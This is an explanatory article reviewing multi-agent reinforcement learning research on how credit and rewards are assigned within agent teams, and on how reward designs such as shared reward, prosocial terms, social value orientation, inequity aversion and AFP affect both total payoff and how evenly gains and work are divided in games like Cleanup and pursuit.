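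It cannot represent the earlier example, where the total was 13 when exactly one of A and C cleaned and 10 otherwise. Cleaning would have to raise A's score when C is idle and lower it when C cleans, but A's score depends only on what A observes and does.

The scores these methods learn are also not payoffs. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an individual score in VDN does not by itself estimate any expected return. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) interprets this score as credit for how well an agent's situation and action predict the team's return. An agent's situation and action can predict that return without contributing to it, for instance if B always stands beside the trees when A is about to pick.

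The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each agent with the amount its arrival adds to the team's total, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. A's arrival adds 12 in the four of six orders where A doesn't come first, so A's credit is 48/6 = 8. C's arrival adds 12 only in the order A, C, B, so C gets 12/6 = 2, and B gets the same. These credits always add up to the total, and the two interchangeable cleaners share the credit for a job that either could have done. Exact calculation takes much more computation as the team grows, because it needs the total for every subset of the team, which is 8 subsets for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

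*COSAC* (2026) adapts counterfactual credit to teams that include language models, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does the same with Shapley credit.

### Do teams need credit methods?

For several years the main test of these methods was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle and the whole team learns from one reward. Two comparisons on this test, in 2020 and 2021, had surprising results. Both used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a critic that used only local information, and found that this matched or outperformed the leading methods that learned a joint value.

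*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested that version and another whose critic also received information about the whole battle. Neither version estimates individual contributions, but both did at least as well as QMIX on most of the 23 maps. On many of these maps, every method won close to 100 per cent of its games. On one map with six units against eight, independent PPO won 84 per cent of its games and QMIX won 9 per cent, though PPO's results varied widely between runs.

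Results in the same work suggest that team size may matter. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, all the methods averaged about 24 with two players. With five players, PPO with the better-informed critic averaged 23.0, VDN 21.3 and independent PPO 20.8.

StarCraft later turned out to be a weak test. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity and the time step. These agents still learned a reasonable policy on all but four of the maps, so much of the challenge was memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers then built a version with random teams and starting positions. QMIX generally did better than PPO on this version, by a wide margin in two scenarios, although PPO was still improving in several others when training stopped.

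*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods on tasks without opponents. PPO with a central critic was among the most consistent, COMA was among the weakest, and value decomposition methods such as QMIX fell behind as teams grew. When seven agents gathered food on a large grid, PPO scored 0.57, QMIX 0.06 and COMA 0.02. But in a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored about 200 and PPO 13. In *VolleyBots* (2025), PPO learned three cooperative drone tasks that QMIX failed to learn.

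Credit could still matter despite these results, because the methods differ in other ways too. QMIX learns from a store of old episodes and PPO from fresh ones, and in *VolleyBots* the same divide appeared when a single drone learned alone, with no teammates to share credit. COMA's poor results are harder to explain this way, since it is also a policy-gradient method with a central critic. The proof supporting COMA assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, but they may be far from exact when the critic has to evaluate many combinations of actions.

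In most of these experiments, all the agents were also copies of one network. If one copy learns to fight, they all do, which makes it harder for a single agent to become lazy. Sunehag and colleagues tested both setups in Fetch, a game in which two agents carry objects through a narrow corridor. Even with value decomposition, one agent became lazy when the two had separate networks, and the problem went away when they shared one. A team can also win nearly every battle with one unit hanging back, so a high win rate is weak evidence that no agent is idle.

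The StarCraft result has still been influential. Zarov and colleagues cite it to explain why they tried training their organisation of language models without individual credit.

### Credit is not a fair share

Credit assignment changes the reward an agent learns from, but it doesn't redistribute the apples. When C does nearly all the cleaning and the payoffs are (6,6,1), C's difference reward is 13, because the apples would stop growing without C. A's difference reward is at most 6, because without A the others would keep their 7 apples and could eat some of A's. C gets the most credit but the fewest apples, and better credit assignment makes it a more dependable cleaner.

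In Checkers, a game built by Sunehag and colleagues, one player scores 10 for each apple and −10 for each lemon, while the other scores 1 and −1. Lemons block the way to the apples. The team does best when the second player eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to the first, much as Sen's pleasure-wizard gets most of the income. A perfect method of assigning credit would help the agents find this plan.

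A method that receives only the team total cannot correct the division. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) states that a designer can always pool individual rewards into a team reward but cannot recover them from it.

A designer could go further and divide the apples according to credit. The Shapley value would give A 8 apples and B and C 2 each, although all three worked for the whole episode. The cleaners get less because either can replace the other. If B broke down, C's share would rise from 2 to 6 for the same work. Dividing the apples equally or by time worked would give each agent 4. If each apple stood for an hour of home care, C's patient would get two hours, however ill they were, because B could also clean.

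## What happened when teams were trained on a shared reward?

Inequality within a team can result from either good or poor learning. If the team earns about as much as any other team in the same game, its unequal split may be one of many ways to divide that total. If it earns far less, some of its agents may be idle because they never learned to help. Readers can tell these cases apart when an experiment reports both the team's total and each agent's share.

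### Three pursuers and one evader

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch one evader on an open plane. At each step, a pursuer picks a direction and moves at top speed. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers and through the widest gap between them. The reward is 50 points for a capture and −0.1 for every step without one.

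Speed stands for skill in this game. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone by running straight at it, but a slower one needs help. Over 125,000 episodes, the researchers lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 times the evader's to 0.4 times, then tested the trained pursuers at fixed speeds in between. Each of the three pursuers had its own network. In one version of the training, all three received the sum of the team's rewards, while in the other, only a pursuer that made the capture was rewarded for it.

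With individual reward, the capture rate fell quickly once the pursuers lost their speed advantage, but with shared reward it held up until they were only half as fast as the evader. Grupen (2023) concludes in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that shared reward is necessary for sophisticated coordination. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares only two rewards in one game.

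The successful teams had fixed roles. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The researchers hadn't assigned these roles. Chance during training determined which pursuer became the capturer, much as it determined which agent became the cleaner in the orchard.

Every pursuer received the same training reward for each capture, so the herders were rewarded as much as the pursuer that caught the evader. The inequality is in how often each pursuer makes the capture. That would matter if making a capture also brought a benefit outside training, for example if three companies each supplied a pursuer and a client paid only the company whose pursuer caught the evader.

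Individual reward did not keep the captures even either. When the pursuers moved at 0.6 to 0.9 times the evader's speed, only one of them ended up earning anything from captures. The other two, no longer getting any positive reward, drifted away from chasing the evader and lost the ability to catch it. Under shared reward, the two that rarely made a capture had still learned to do something useful. The experiment shows that sharing the reward can lead to an uneven division, but not that it always leads to a less even one than individual reward does.

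### Measuring who makes the capture

Grupen and colleagues measure team fairness using mutual information, written I(R;Z), which is how much knowing R reveals about Z. R lists the reward each pursuer earned individually, which records who made the capture. Z represents traits that should not affect the outcome, in this case each pursuer's identity. Team fairness is exact when I(R;Z) = 0, meaning that the rewards are unrelated to identity, and approximate when I(R;Z) stays below some small limit.

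The researchers score a team by how far its spread of captures falls short of a perfectly even one. They measure spread by entropy, the sum of −p × log p over the pursuers, where p is a pursuer's share of the captures. With base-2 logarithms, three equal shares have an entropy of 1.58 bits. If one pursuer makes 80 per cent of the captures and the others make 10 per cent each, the entropy is 0.92 bits, so the team scores 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66. If one pursuer makes every capture, the entropy is 0 and the team scores 1.58.

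As with the Gini coefficient, a team can score well on this measure by failing. When the pursuers moved at less than 0.9 times the evader's speed, the score also fell for the teams with fixed roles. The researchers attributed this partly to missed captures, since all three pursuers share equally in failure. The score also covers only captures, so it would not change if the herders had to travel twice as far as the capturer.

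### Making the pursuers interchangeable

The researchers' first remedy, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), gives all three pursuers the same network. Equivariance here means that if two pursuers swap positions, their actions swap too.

The proof that this is fair compares each chase with one in which A and B have swapped starting positions. Because A and B run the same network and have the same speed and abilities, the second chase unfolds like the first with their roles exchanged. If B makes the capture in the first, A makes it in the second. As long as both starting arrangements are equally likely, every chase that B wins has an equally likely counterpart that A wins, and vice versa. Over all starting positions, each pursuer therefore has the same chance of making the capture.

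This guarantee is about chances, like the coin toss in Diamond's example, so one pursuer can still make the capture in any given chase while the others do the herding. The guarantee depends on the two assumptions in the proof, and it fails if one pursuer is faster or always starts in a better place.

In tests with pursuers as fast as the evader, Fair-E spread the captures almost evenly. But when the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9 times the evader's, Fair-E's capture rate dropped steeply, while the teams with separate networks kept succeeding. Grupen and colleagues explain that slow pursuers need different roles and that Fair-E prevents them. The claim that Fair-E prevents roles may be too strong, because the proof only requires that pursuers swap actions when they swap positions. A rule such as "the pursuer farthest from the evader waits while the other two drive it" would meet this requirement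 and still create roles. The drop shows that training did not find a good rule of this kind, but one may still exist.

The second remedy, Fairness through Equivariance Regularization (Fair-ER), keeps the networks separate but penalises differences between them. For a given situation, the penalty for each pair of pursuers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the directions their networks choose. It is 0 if they choose the same direction, 1 if the directions are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward for captures.

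With λ at 0.5 or below, the teams performed between Fair-E and unconstrained training. With λ = 1, they did worse than Fair-E. Fairness reduced captures only slightly until the pursuers slowed to about 0.8 times the evader's speed, when captures dropped at the larger values of λ. Values from 0.1 to 0.5 delayed that drop until about 0.7 times the evader's speed, but made the teams slightly less fair. Pursuers slower than the evader need one another, so some teamwork is compatible with an even spread of captures. But the results come from one game with five training runs, and the speed at which fairness starts to reduce captures substantially would probably differ in other settings.

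### How much more does a team earn?

A shared reward also raises the total in games other than the pursuit game. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used PPO to compare individual and shared reward in nine games. For Cleanup, they trained seven agents for 300 million steps in 1,000-step episodes.

| Game | What an agent can gain from at others' expense | Return with individual reward | Return with shared reward |
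|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking a coin of the other agent's colour | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | Stripping the trees bare | 67 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Stripping the trees bare | 71 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with two entrances | Stripping the trees bare | 69 | 342 |
| Cleanup | Leaving the cleaning to others | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mining iron alone instead of gold together | 446 | 726 |
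| Mushrooms | Eating the kind that benefits only the eater | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Keeping tokens that triple when given away | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Collecting "defect" tokens | 144 | 227 |

Teams trained on a shared reward did better than those trained on individual rewards in all nine games. The difference was largest in Cleanup, where agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves ended up with none. Any fairness objection to shared reward has to account for this result, because individual rewards don't protect anyone when they leave every agent with nothing.

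These figures are team totals, though, and don't measure how much each agent got. Training on the full total also did not always produce the best result. In Cleanup, the team earned 1,780 when agents were rewarded half as much for a teammate's apple as for their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions helped.

### Seven separate networks in Cleanup

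An experiment in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* did record what each agent received. Seven agents, each with its own network, played the SocialJax version of Cleanup. In one condition, all the agents learned from the sum of their expected returns. In the other, they learned from the sum of the logarithms of those returns, an objective called proportional fairness that gives more weight to gains by agents that have little.

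Teams trained on the plain sum ended up collecting about 40 apples per episode. Two agents harvested, while the other five cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient was near 0.8. It would be 0.71 if the two harvesters split the apples equally, so 0.8 would mean that one of them took about four-fifths. Teams trained with proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts.

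The fairer team's total was three times the unequal team's, even though the latter was trained to maximise the total. Sacrificing five agents therefore wasn't necessary for a high total, and at least part of this result is due to failed learning.

The researchers similarly explain that when the reward is the team's total, an agent's reward may have little to do with its own actions, so the agents get stuck in poor policies. They also say that seven agents were too few to make apples scarce in their setup, so an idle agent could probably have raised the total just by going to the trees and eating. Even the fair objective had its worst results, on both apples and equality, when every agent gave the others' returns as much weight as its own.

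Training was also short, at 300,000 steps, a thousandth of the number Guo and colleagues used for Cleanup. Episodes ran for 100 steps instead of 1,000. The researchers chose short episodes to study the effect of starting positions, because an agent that starts near the apples has an advantage even when it moves at random. In SocialJax, no new waste enters the river for the first 50 steps. If the experiment kept that setting, waste entered only in the second half of each episode, which left little time for agents to benefit from cleaning.

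The sum-trained team collected about 0.4 apples per step, while the shared-reward team in SocialJax collected almost 1. Other settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that longer training would have helped. The team might still have fallen short of the best possible total, since even after 300 million steps the SocialJax team earned only a little over half as much as agents trained on a partly individual reward.

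It is also unclear how many of the five agents without apples were idle, because the experiment measured apples and their distribution but not cleaning. Guo and colleagues use total cleaning in OpenSocialJax to tell specialisation from free-riding. Measuring it here would have shown whether the team had too many cleaners or too many idle agents.

### High totals with uneven shares

Poor learning is a less likely explanation for the results in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. Four Cleanup agents learned from the team's average return. One monopolised the apples while another mainly cleaned, and the Gini coefficient was 0.56. A second team used a method that adjusts an agent's training when improving its own return conflicts with improving the team's. It earned a comparable average with a Gini coefficient of 0.22. The agents could therefore have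 divided the returns much more evenly with little or no loss in total return, but training on the average did not favour that division.

In Cleanup, two agents always started near the waste and two near the trees, which made inequality more likely. The researchers averaged their results over only four training runs. Agents trained on individual reward had a Gini coefficient of 0.52, almost as high as the shared-reward team's, but they never learned to play the game well, so the figure reflects how they divided a small harvest. In Commons Harvest, where two agents always started near the apples, the shared-reward team's coefficient was only 0.18, compared with 0.14 for individual reward.

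The same researchers also ran a version of Coins in which the highest total requires an unequal split. Two agents, green and red, each get 1 point for any coin they collect, but collecting a coin of the other's colour takes 2 points from the other agent. Fifteen out of every sixteen coins are green. The total is highest when each agent collects only its own colour, which gives green about fifteen times as many points as red. Agents that learned from the average return did this, with a Gini coefficient of 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two agents with no negative payoffs. The inequality here comes from learning the task well, and reducing it would lower the total.

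Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, almost entirely avoided the problem of noisy training signals by having a language model write a program instead of training networks. The program controlled all ten agents in Cleanup and had access to the whole map. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. In some runs the score was the team's total reward, and in others it was the reward of the worst-off agent. In this version of Cleanup, an agent loses 1 point for each cleaning shot, so a full-time cleaner ends up below zero.

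| Model writing the program | Score to maximise | Total per step | Gini coefficient | Worst-off agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Team total | 3.20 | 0.45 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.02 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Team total | 3.12 | 0.34 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.09 | 179 |

When the score was the total, the programs made some agents clean all the time, and none of the four runs included a mechanism for sharing the burden. When the score was the worst-off agent's payoff, three of the four runs used a schedule that rotated the cleaning, and in the fourth all the agents switched between cleaning and picking together. Rotation lowered the total by about 1 per cent with Gemini and by 18 per cent with Sonnet, which Gallego attributes to Sonnet's greater difficulty in writing complex coordination. Each row of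 the table covers only two runs, but the differences in the worst-off agent's payoff are very large.

Maximising the total does not always lead to unequal outcomes. Gallego also tested Gathering, a game in which four agents collect apples that grow back on a timer and nobody has to do unpaid work. Programs that maximised the total had Gini coefficients of 0.02 and 0.04. Each agent took its own territory, which avoided wasted trips and happened to divide the apples evenly.

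Unfairness seems to depend more on whether some work earns no individual reward than on whether agents learn from exactly the team's total reward. Mohamed and colleagues trained five Cleanup agents with nine reward designs, most of which combined an agent's own reward with the others' in some way. In eight of the designs, the two agents that earned least themselves did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning, which earns the cleaner nothing directly.

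### What changes when agents share one network

Researchers often train all the agents as copies of one network, as in most of the StarCraft experiments. This is called parameter sharing, and it makes it harder for a single agent to become lazy.

Copies of one network can still behave differently because each acts on its own observations, which differ. Suppose A, B and C run the same network, which follows the rule "clean if you are the closest to the river, otherwise pick apples". If they start in random places, different agents clean in different episodes. If C always starts beside the river, C cleans every time and gets 1 apple to the others' 6.

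An identity label has the same effect as a fixed starting place. Gallego gave all ten agents the same program, but the program could read each agent's number, so it could make certain agents permanent cleaners or use the number and the clock to rotate the job. Network designers often add such labels so that copies of a network can take on different roles. The label also removes the guarantee in Grupen and colleagues' proof, because swapping two agents' positions no longer swaps what they do.

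Sharing a network may make little difference to the team's total return. Guo and colleagues trained Cleanup agents with shared and with separate networks and found nearly identical learning curves. But those curves track total returns, so they cannot show whether some agents always cleaned when networks were separate, while agents sharing a network took turns.

Giving each agent its own network makes permanent roles easier to learn, because each network can specialise regardless of where its agent starts. The pursuit teams with one main capturer had separate networks, as did the seven Cleanup agents, of whom only two harvested. The Cleanup experiment used separate networks to allow a wider range of behaviour, on the grounds that a shared network builds in similar behaviour from the start. It did not repeat the comparison with a shared network, so it is unclear how much of the difference between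 40 and 120 apples would have remained.

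## Which reward designs for mixed motives divide the gains more evenly?

Researchers call games like the orchard mixed-motive because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A designer can encourage cooperation in these games without pooling all the rewards. One way is to keep each agent's own payoff in its training reward and add a term that depends on how the others are doing. Another is to let agents transfer reward to one another. Both can raise the total payoff, but only some versions also divide it more evenly.

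### Adding a share of the others' success

A prosocial reward adds part of what the others earned. Each agent learns from

own payoff + w × (average payoff of the others),

where w is the weight on the others. Apart from its scale, this is the same as reward exchange, in which an agent keeps a share s of its own payoff, with w = (1 − s)/s. The earlier threshold of s = 0.4 corresponds to w = 1.5, and with any larger weight C's training reward is higher under (6,6,1) than under (4,4,4). A and B get 6 + 3.5w under (6,6,1) and 4 + 4w under (4,4,4), so they also do better from the unequal division as long as w is below 4. For any weight between 1.5 and 4, training therefore pushes all three agents towards leaving C with one apple.

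Like a team total, the formula never compares one agent with another.

Published weights often look much smaller than these because they apply to running totals. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare totals that fade over time, as do several later designs. If a running total keeps 97.5 per cent of its value at each step, a single apple counts for 1, then 0.975, then 0.951 and so on, adding up to 40. A weight of 0.03 on the running total then has about the same effect as a weight of 1.2 on the apples.

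### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a psychology term for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. This research uses two forms of it, which can lead to different results.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a target. They describe a division of rewards by an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if the agent has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others' average, and 90° if it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

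own payoff − w × (distance between the actual angle and the target).

Under (6,6,1), the angle is about 81° for C and 30° for A and B. An agent with a 45° target loses reward in either position. An agent with a 90° target, which McKee and colleagues call altruistic, loses least when its own reward is small compared with the others'. Suppose all three agents are altruistic and lose 0.1 points for each degree they are from the target. Each gets a training reward of −0.5 for (4,4,4), but for (6,6,1) C gets about 0.05 and A and B each get about 0.03, so training again favours the unequal division for all three.

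Mohamed and colleagues use the other form, in which an angle φ sets fixed weights:

own payoff + w × (cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × others' average).

This reward has no target, so it is a prosocial reward with its weights written differently. At φ = 45°, the others' average payoff never gets more weight than the agent's own, however large w is. At φ = 0°, the added term only rescales the agent's own payoff.

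McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of trees. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows their equality scores converted to Gini coefficients and omits two populations that earned almost nothing.

| Targets in the population | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: Gini | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: Gini |
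|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.10 | −10 | – |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.03 | 1 | – |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.71 | 564 | 0.59 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.24 | 1,939 | 0.13 |

The all-altruist populations were productive but very unequal. An altruist scores well only if another agent eats the apples, so a few agents specialised in eating while the rest worked for them. Populations with varied targets shared rewards much more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much reward.

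McKee and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety in agents' targets, but they did not test a population in which every agent's target was 75°, so a less extreme average may explain part of it. In Cleanup, they also found no significant evidence that variety mattered more when the average target was high.

Guo and colleagues tested the same target-angle design in SocialJax, giving every agent the same angle. In Cleanup, total reward rose from almost nothing at 0° to 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. They compared totals and counts of cooperative acts, which would not reveal the kind of split that McKee and colleagues found among altruists. In Commons Harvest, they noticed that altruistic agents sometimes left apples on the trees for others, which lowered the total.

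### Penalising gaps

Inequity aversion does compare agents. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, an agent learns from

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of it) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others).

Each average covers all the other agents and counts zero for any that are not ahead or behind. Under (6,6,1), C is 5 behind both A and B, so its training reward is 1 − 5α. A is 5 ahead of C and level with B, so its average lead is 2.5 and its training reward is 6 − 2.5β. If β is above 0.8, A's training reward is less than the 4 it would get from taking turns.

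The two penalties lead to different behaviour because an agent has different ways of reducing each one. A can shrink its lead by leaving apples for C, or by cleaning the river, which makes more apples grow while A isn't eating any. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents soon learn by trial and error that cleaning reduces the penalty fastest. In their experiments with five agents penalised for being ahead, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The team earned a high return, but the penalty did not make all five agents do equal work.

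C is behind, and more cleaning won't help it catch up if A and B eat the extra apples. But if C uses the fining beam on A, C loses 1 point and A loses 50, so the payoffs become (−44, 6, 0). Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5. With that α and no penalty for being ahead, C's training reward rises from −24 to −15, even though its own payoff falls and the team's total drops from 13 to −38.

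Fines can still help when agents take too much. In Commons Harvest, one agent penalised for falling behind the others was enough to make a team of five harvest more sustainably, because it fined the others when they overharvested. The fines used up much of the gain. In Cleanup, the same penalty for falling behind did not help, since fining an agent for eating does little to get it to clean.

Both penalties also help agents learn because they arrive early. An agent that eats while others clean is penalised within a few steps, long before the team runs short of apples. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

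The design has two practical weaknesses. Every agent must observe everyone else's running total, and agents penalised for being ahead are easy to exploit. An agent without the penalty can stay among the trees while the penalised agents clean, so Hughes and colleagues needed nearly the whole team to have the penalty.

### Estimating what others earn

Outside a simulation, an agent may be able to see what another agent does but not what reward it gets. Mohamed and colleagues designed agents for this situation. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies that model to the observations and actions of the others. An agent that has earned a point by eating an apple can recognise when another agent earns one the same way.

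They tested prosocial reward, social value orientation and inequity aversion with both true rewards and these estimates. They also tried using the estimates in two ways. One version adds the social term to the agent's reward. The other changes the advantage instead, so that an action gets more credit when the others do well.

Some versions include a look-ahead because running totals leave out rewards that are about to arrive. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low total, even though apples are about to grow for it. The look-ahead adds an estimate of what each agent will earn next, made by the critic of the agent doing the comparing. Suppose A has recently eaten three apples and C none, but A's critic predicts two more for A and four for C. A's lead is then 5 − 4 = 1 instead of 3.

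The table shows results for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs.

| Design | Team total | Poorest agent | Nash welfare | Share of cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 248 | 5 | 37 | not reported |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 96% |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 65 | 86% |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 | at least 71% |
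| Prosocial, estimates used in the advantage | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion, estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 51% |

The design in the last row came close to an equal division. An equal share of its total would be 271 apples, and the poorest agent got 252. The two lowest earners did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent if everyone had done the same amount. The total was about 12 per cent lower than with the prosocial reward. The prosocial results varied so much between runs that the real cost could be larger, or there might be none. (A different setting of social value orientation averaged 1,710 apples, more than any design in the table, but it also left the poorest agent with nothing.)

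Agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, but only the agents using estimates had the look-ahead, so we can't conclude that estimates are better. When Mohamed and colleagues combined true rewards with a large penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating, so the version in the table uses a small penalty. The researchers think the agents reacted to gaps that were about to close, because running totals make a cleaner look much worse off than it is. The look-ahead largely corrects this, and it roughly doubled the total for inequity-averse agents using estimates.

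The loss in total apples from sharing evenly also depended on the size of the team. Seven agents trained with the prosocial design collected 2,609 apples, but two of them got none. Under inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead, the agents collected 1,006, or 61 per cent less, and the poorest got 100. With prosocial estimates in the advantage, they collected 1,953. This design had the highest Nash welfare of the seven-agent designs, although the two poorest agents did 86 per cent of the cleaning and received 5 per cent of the apples.

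With three agents, inequity aversion produced a higher total payoff (820 against 664) and a higher payoff for the poorest agent (216 against 160) when it used true rewards than when it used estimates and look-ahead. The 12 per cent figure therefore applies only to teams of five.

### Where the even design failed

In all of these Cleanup experiments, each agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the view to a 15 × 15 window, agents using inequity aversion with estimates and look-ahead collected no apples. The reward estimates were as accurate as before. But to look ahead, an agent now had to judge another agent's prospects from a view of the map it might never have had itself, and so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

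Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111 apples. In the second, inequity-averse agents with true rewards collected 573 apples without a look-ahead and none with it. Giving the agents memory raised the even design's total to about 400. Agents trained with the prosocial design that uses estimates in the advantage collected far more, about 1,280 apples, or 1,725 with memory.

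In Commons Harvest, the reward designs had problems even when agents could see everything. Seven agents trained on individual reward collected 211 apples in total, and the poorest got 28. The prosocial reward with true rewards raised the total to 657, but one agent took about 560 of them. Inequity aversion with true rewards averaged −1,935, which is only possible if agents spend their time fining one another. Results varied greatly between runs, so that average mostly reflects the worst runs.

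With the design that divided the gains so evenly in Cleanup, agents collected 271 apples in this game, but the poorest agent got only 0.3. A second setting, chosen for Nash welfare, left the poorest agent better off, but the agents collected no more apples than they did with individual rewards. Mohamed and colleagues note that their reward estimates were weakest in this game because the huge penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what the model learned.

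The poorest agent did better under a control that only rescaled each agent's own payoff than under any social term. Agents trained with this control collected 302 apples, with 31 going to the poorest agent, and had the highest Nash welfare of any design in the game. Changing the scale of a reward can affect how well agents learn, so a fairer result does not necessarily mean the social term is working.

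### Taking turns at a job that cannot be split

Agents can share the cleaning within one episode, but some jobs can't be shared this way. In Escape Room, another game in the same experiments, three of five agents must pull a lever at once to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent standing at the open door earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Under every design whose agents consistently reached the door, the same two agents left and the same three pulled the lever in each episode.

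Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated earnings over past episodes. An agent that was ahead in the ledger got less reward for further gains. With inequity-averse agents, this spread the payoff-reducing role across the team in all eight runs, and the lowest earner's average payoff rose from −1 to 1.27.

The total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents did not coordinate whose turn it was. On the first step, each pulled the lever with probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull in 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18 per cent of episodes, which is what the researchers observed. Giving the agents better records of past earnings did not help, because they still had no way to agree on a rota.

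In Cleanup, the researchers tried the ledger in 24 settings with the prosocial design that uses estimates in the advantage, and none clearly improved on having no ledger.

### When agents earn at different rates

A reward that penalises unequal payoffs can go wrong if some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, changed Commons Harvest so that five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the penalties for falling behind were so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation with a target angle, the low earners kept playing but aimed their beams at the high earners. In this version, a hit removes an agent from play for 25 steps, which narrows the gap.

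Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to measure each agent against its own record. They replace an agent's running total with

(current total − its lowest so far) ÷ (its highest so far − its lowest so far).

Under this design, an agent earning half as much per apple can score as well as one earning the full amount. The design also allows a stronger social term for agents with more influence. Each agent can observe only how the agents within its view are doing, and it gets older information about the rest from them. With these changes, the low earners stopped singling out the high earners, and both groups cooperated more. The researchers report returns and aggression separately for each type of agent, which shows more about distribution than a team total would.

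The adjustment's weakness is that it uses the highest total an agent has received so far, not the highest it could have earned. Suppose A's running total has ranged from 0 to 6, and C's from 0 to 1 because C is always cleaning. When both are at their highest, each scores 1 and the gap disappears. This makes sense if C gets less from every apple, but it hides the unfairness if C has less because it does all the cleaning.

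Mohamed and colleagues also tested Cleanup with two of the five agents earning 2 points per apple instead of 1. Their even design gave all five agents similar numbers of apples, so those two received about twice the payoff of the others. Whether that is fair depends on what the apples and points stand for.

### Combining altruism and fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* proposes a design, abbreviated AFP, that puts concern for others and concern for equality into one formula. For two agents, each learns from

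(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ controls how much inequality matters. With ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average. Lower values of ρ give more influence to whichever return is smaller. As ρ approaches 0 with equal weights, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. The returns cover the rest of the episode, so an agent that has just cleaned gets credit for the apples it is about to eat, as it does with a look-ahead.

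Suppose two agents can split eight apples as (4,4) or (7,1), and each puts a weight of 0.3 on its own return. The equal split gives both a training reward of 4, whatever ρ is. Under the unequal split with ρ = 1, the agent with one apple gets a reward of 5.2, so training favours its sacrifice. With ρ = 0.2, the value the researchers chose for Cleanup, it gets 4.2, and with ρ = −1, it gets 2.5. The Cleanup setting therefore removes most but not quite all of the incentive for self-sacrifice.

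The researchers tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning shots failed. Both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs with AFP, in two with inequity aversion, and in none when both learned from their average reward. The AFP pairs earned 72 per cent more than the pairs trained on the average reward.

They also measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent has everything, to 1. Rewards scored 0.77 with AFP, 0.60 with inequity aversion and 0.06 with the shared average. Cleaning work scored 0.74, 0.22 and 0, respectively. This is one of the few experiments that measured how evenly both rewards and work were divided.

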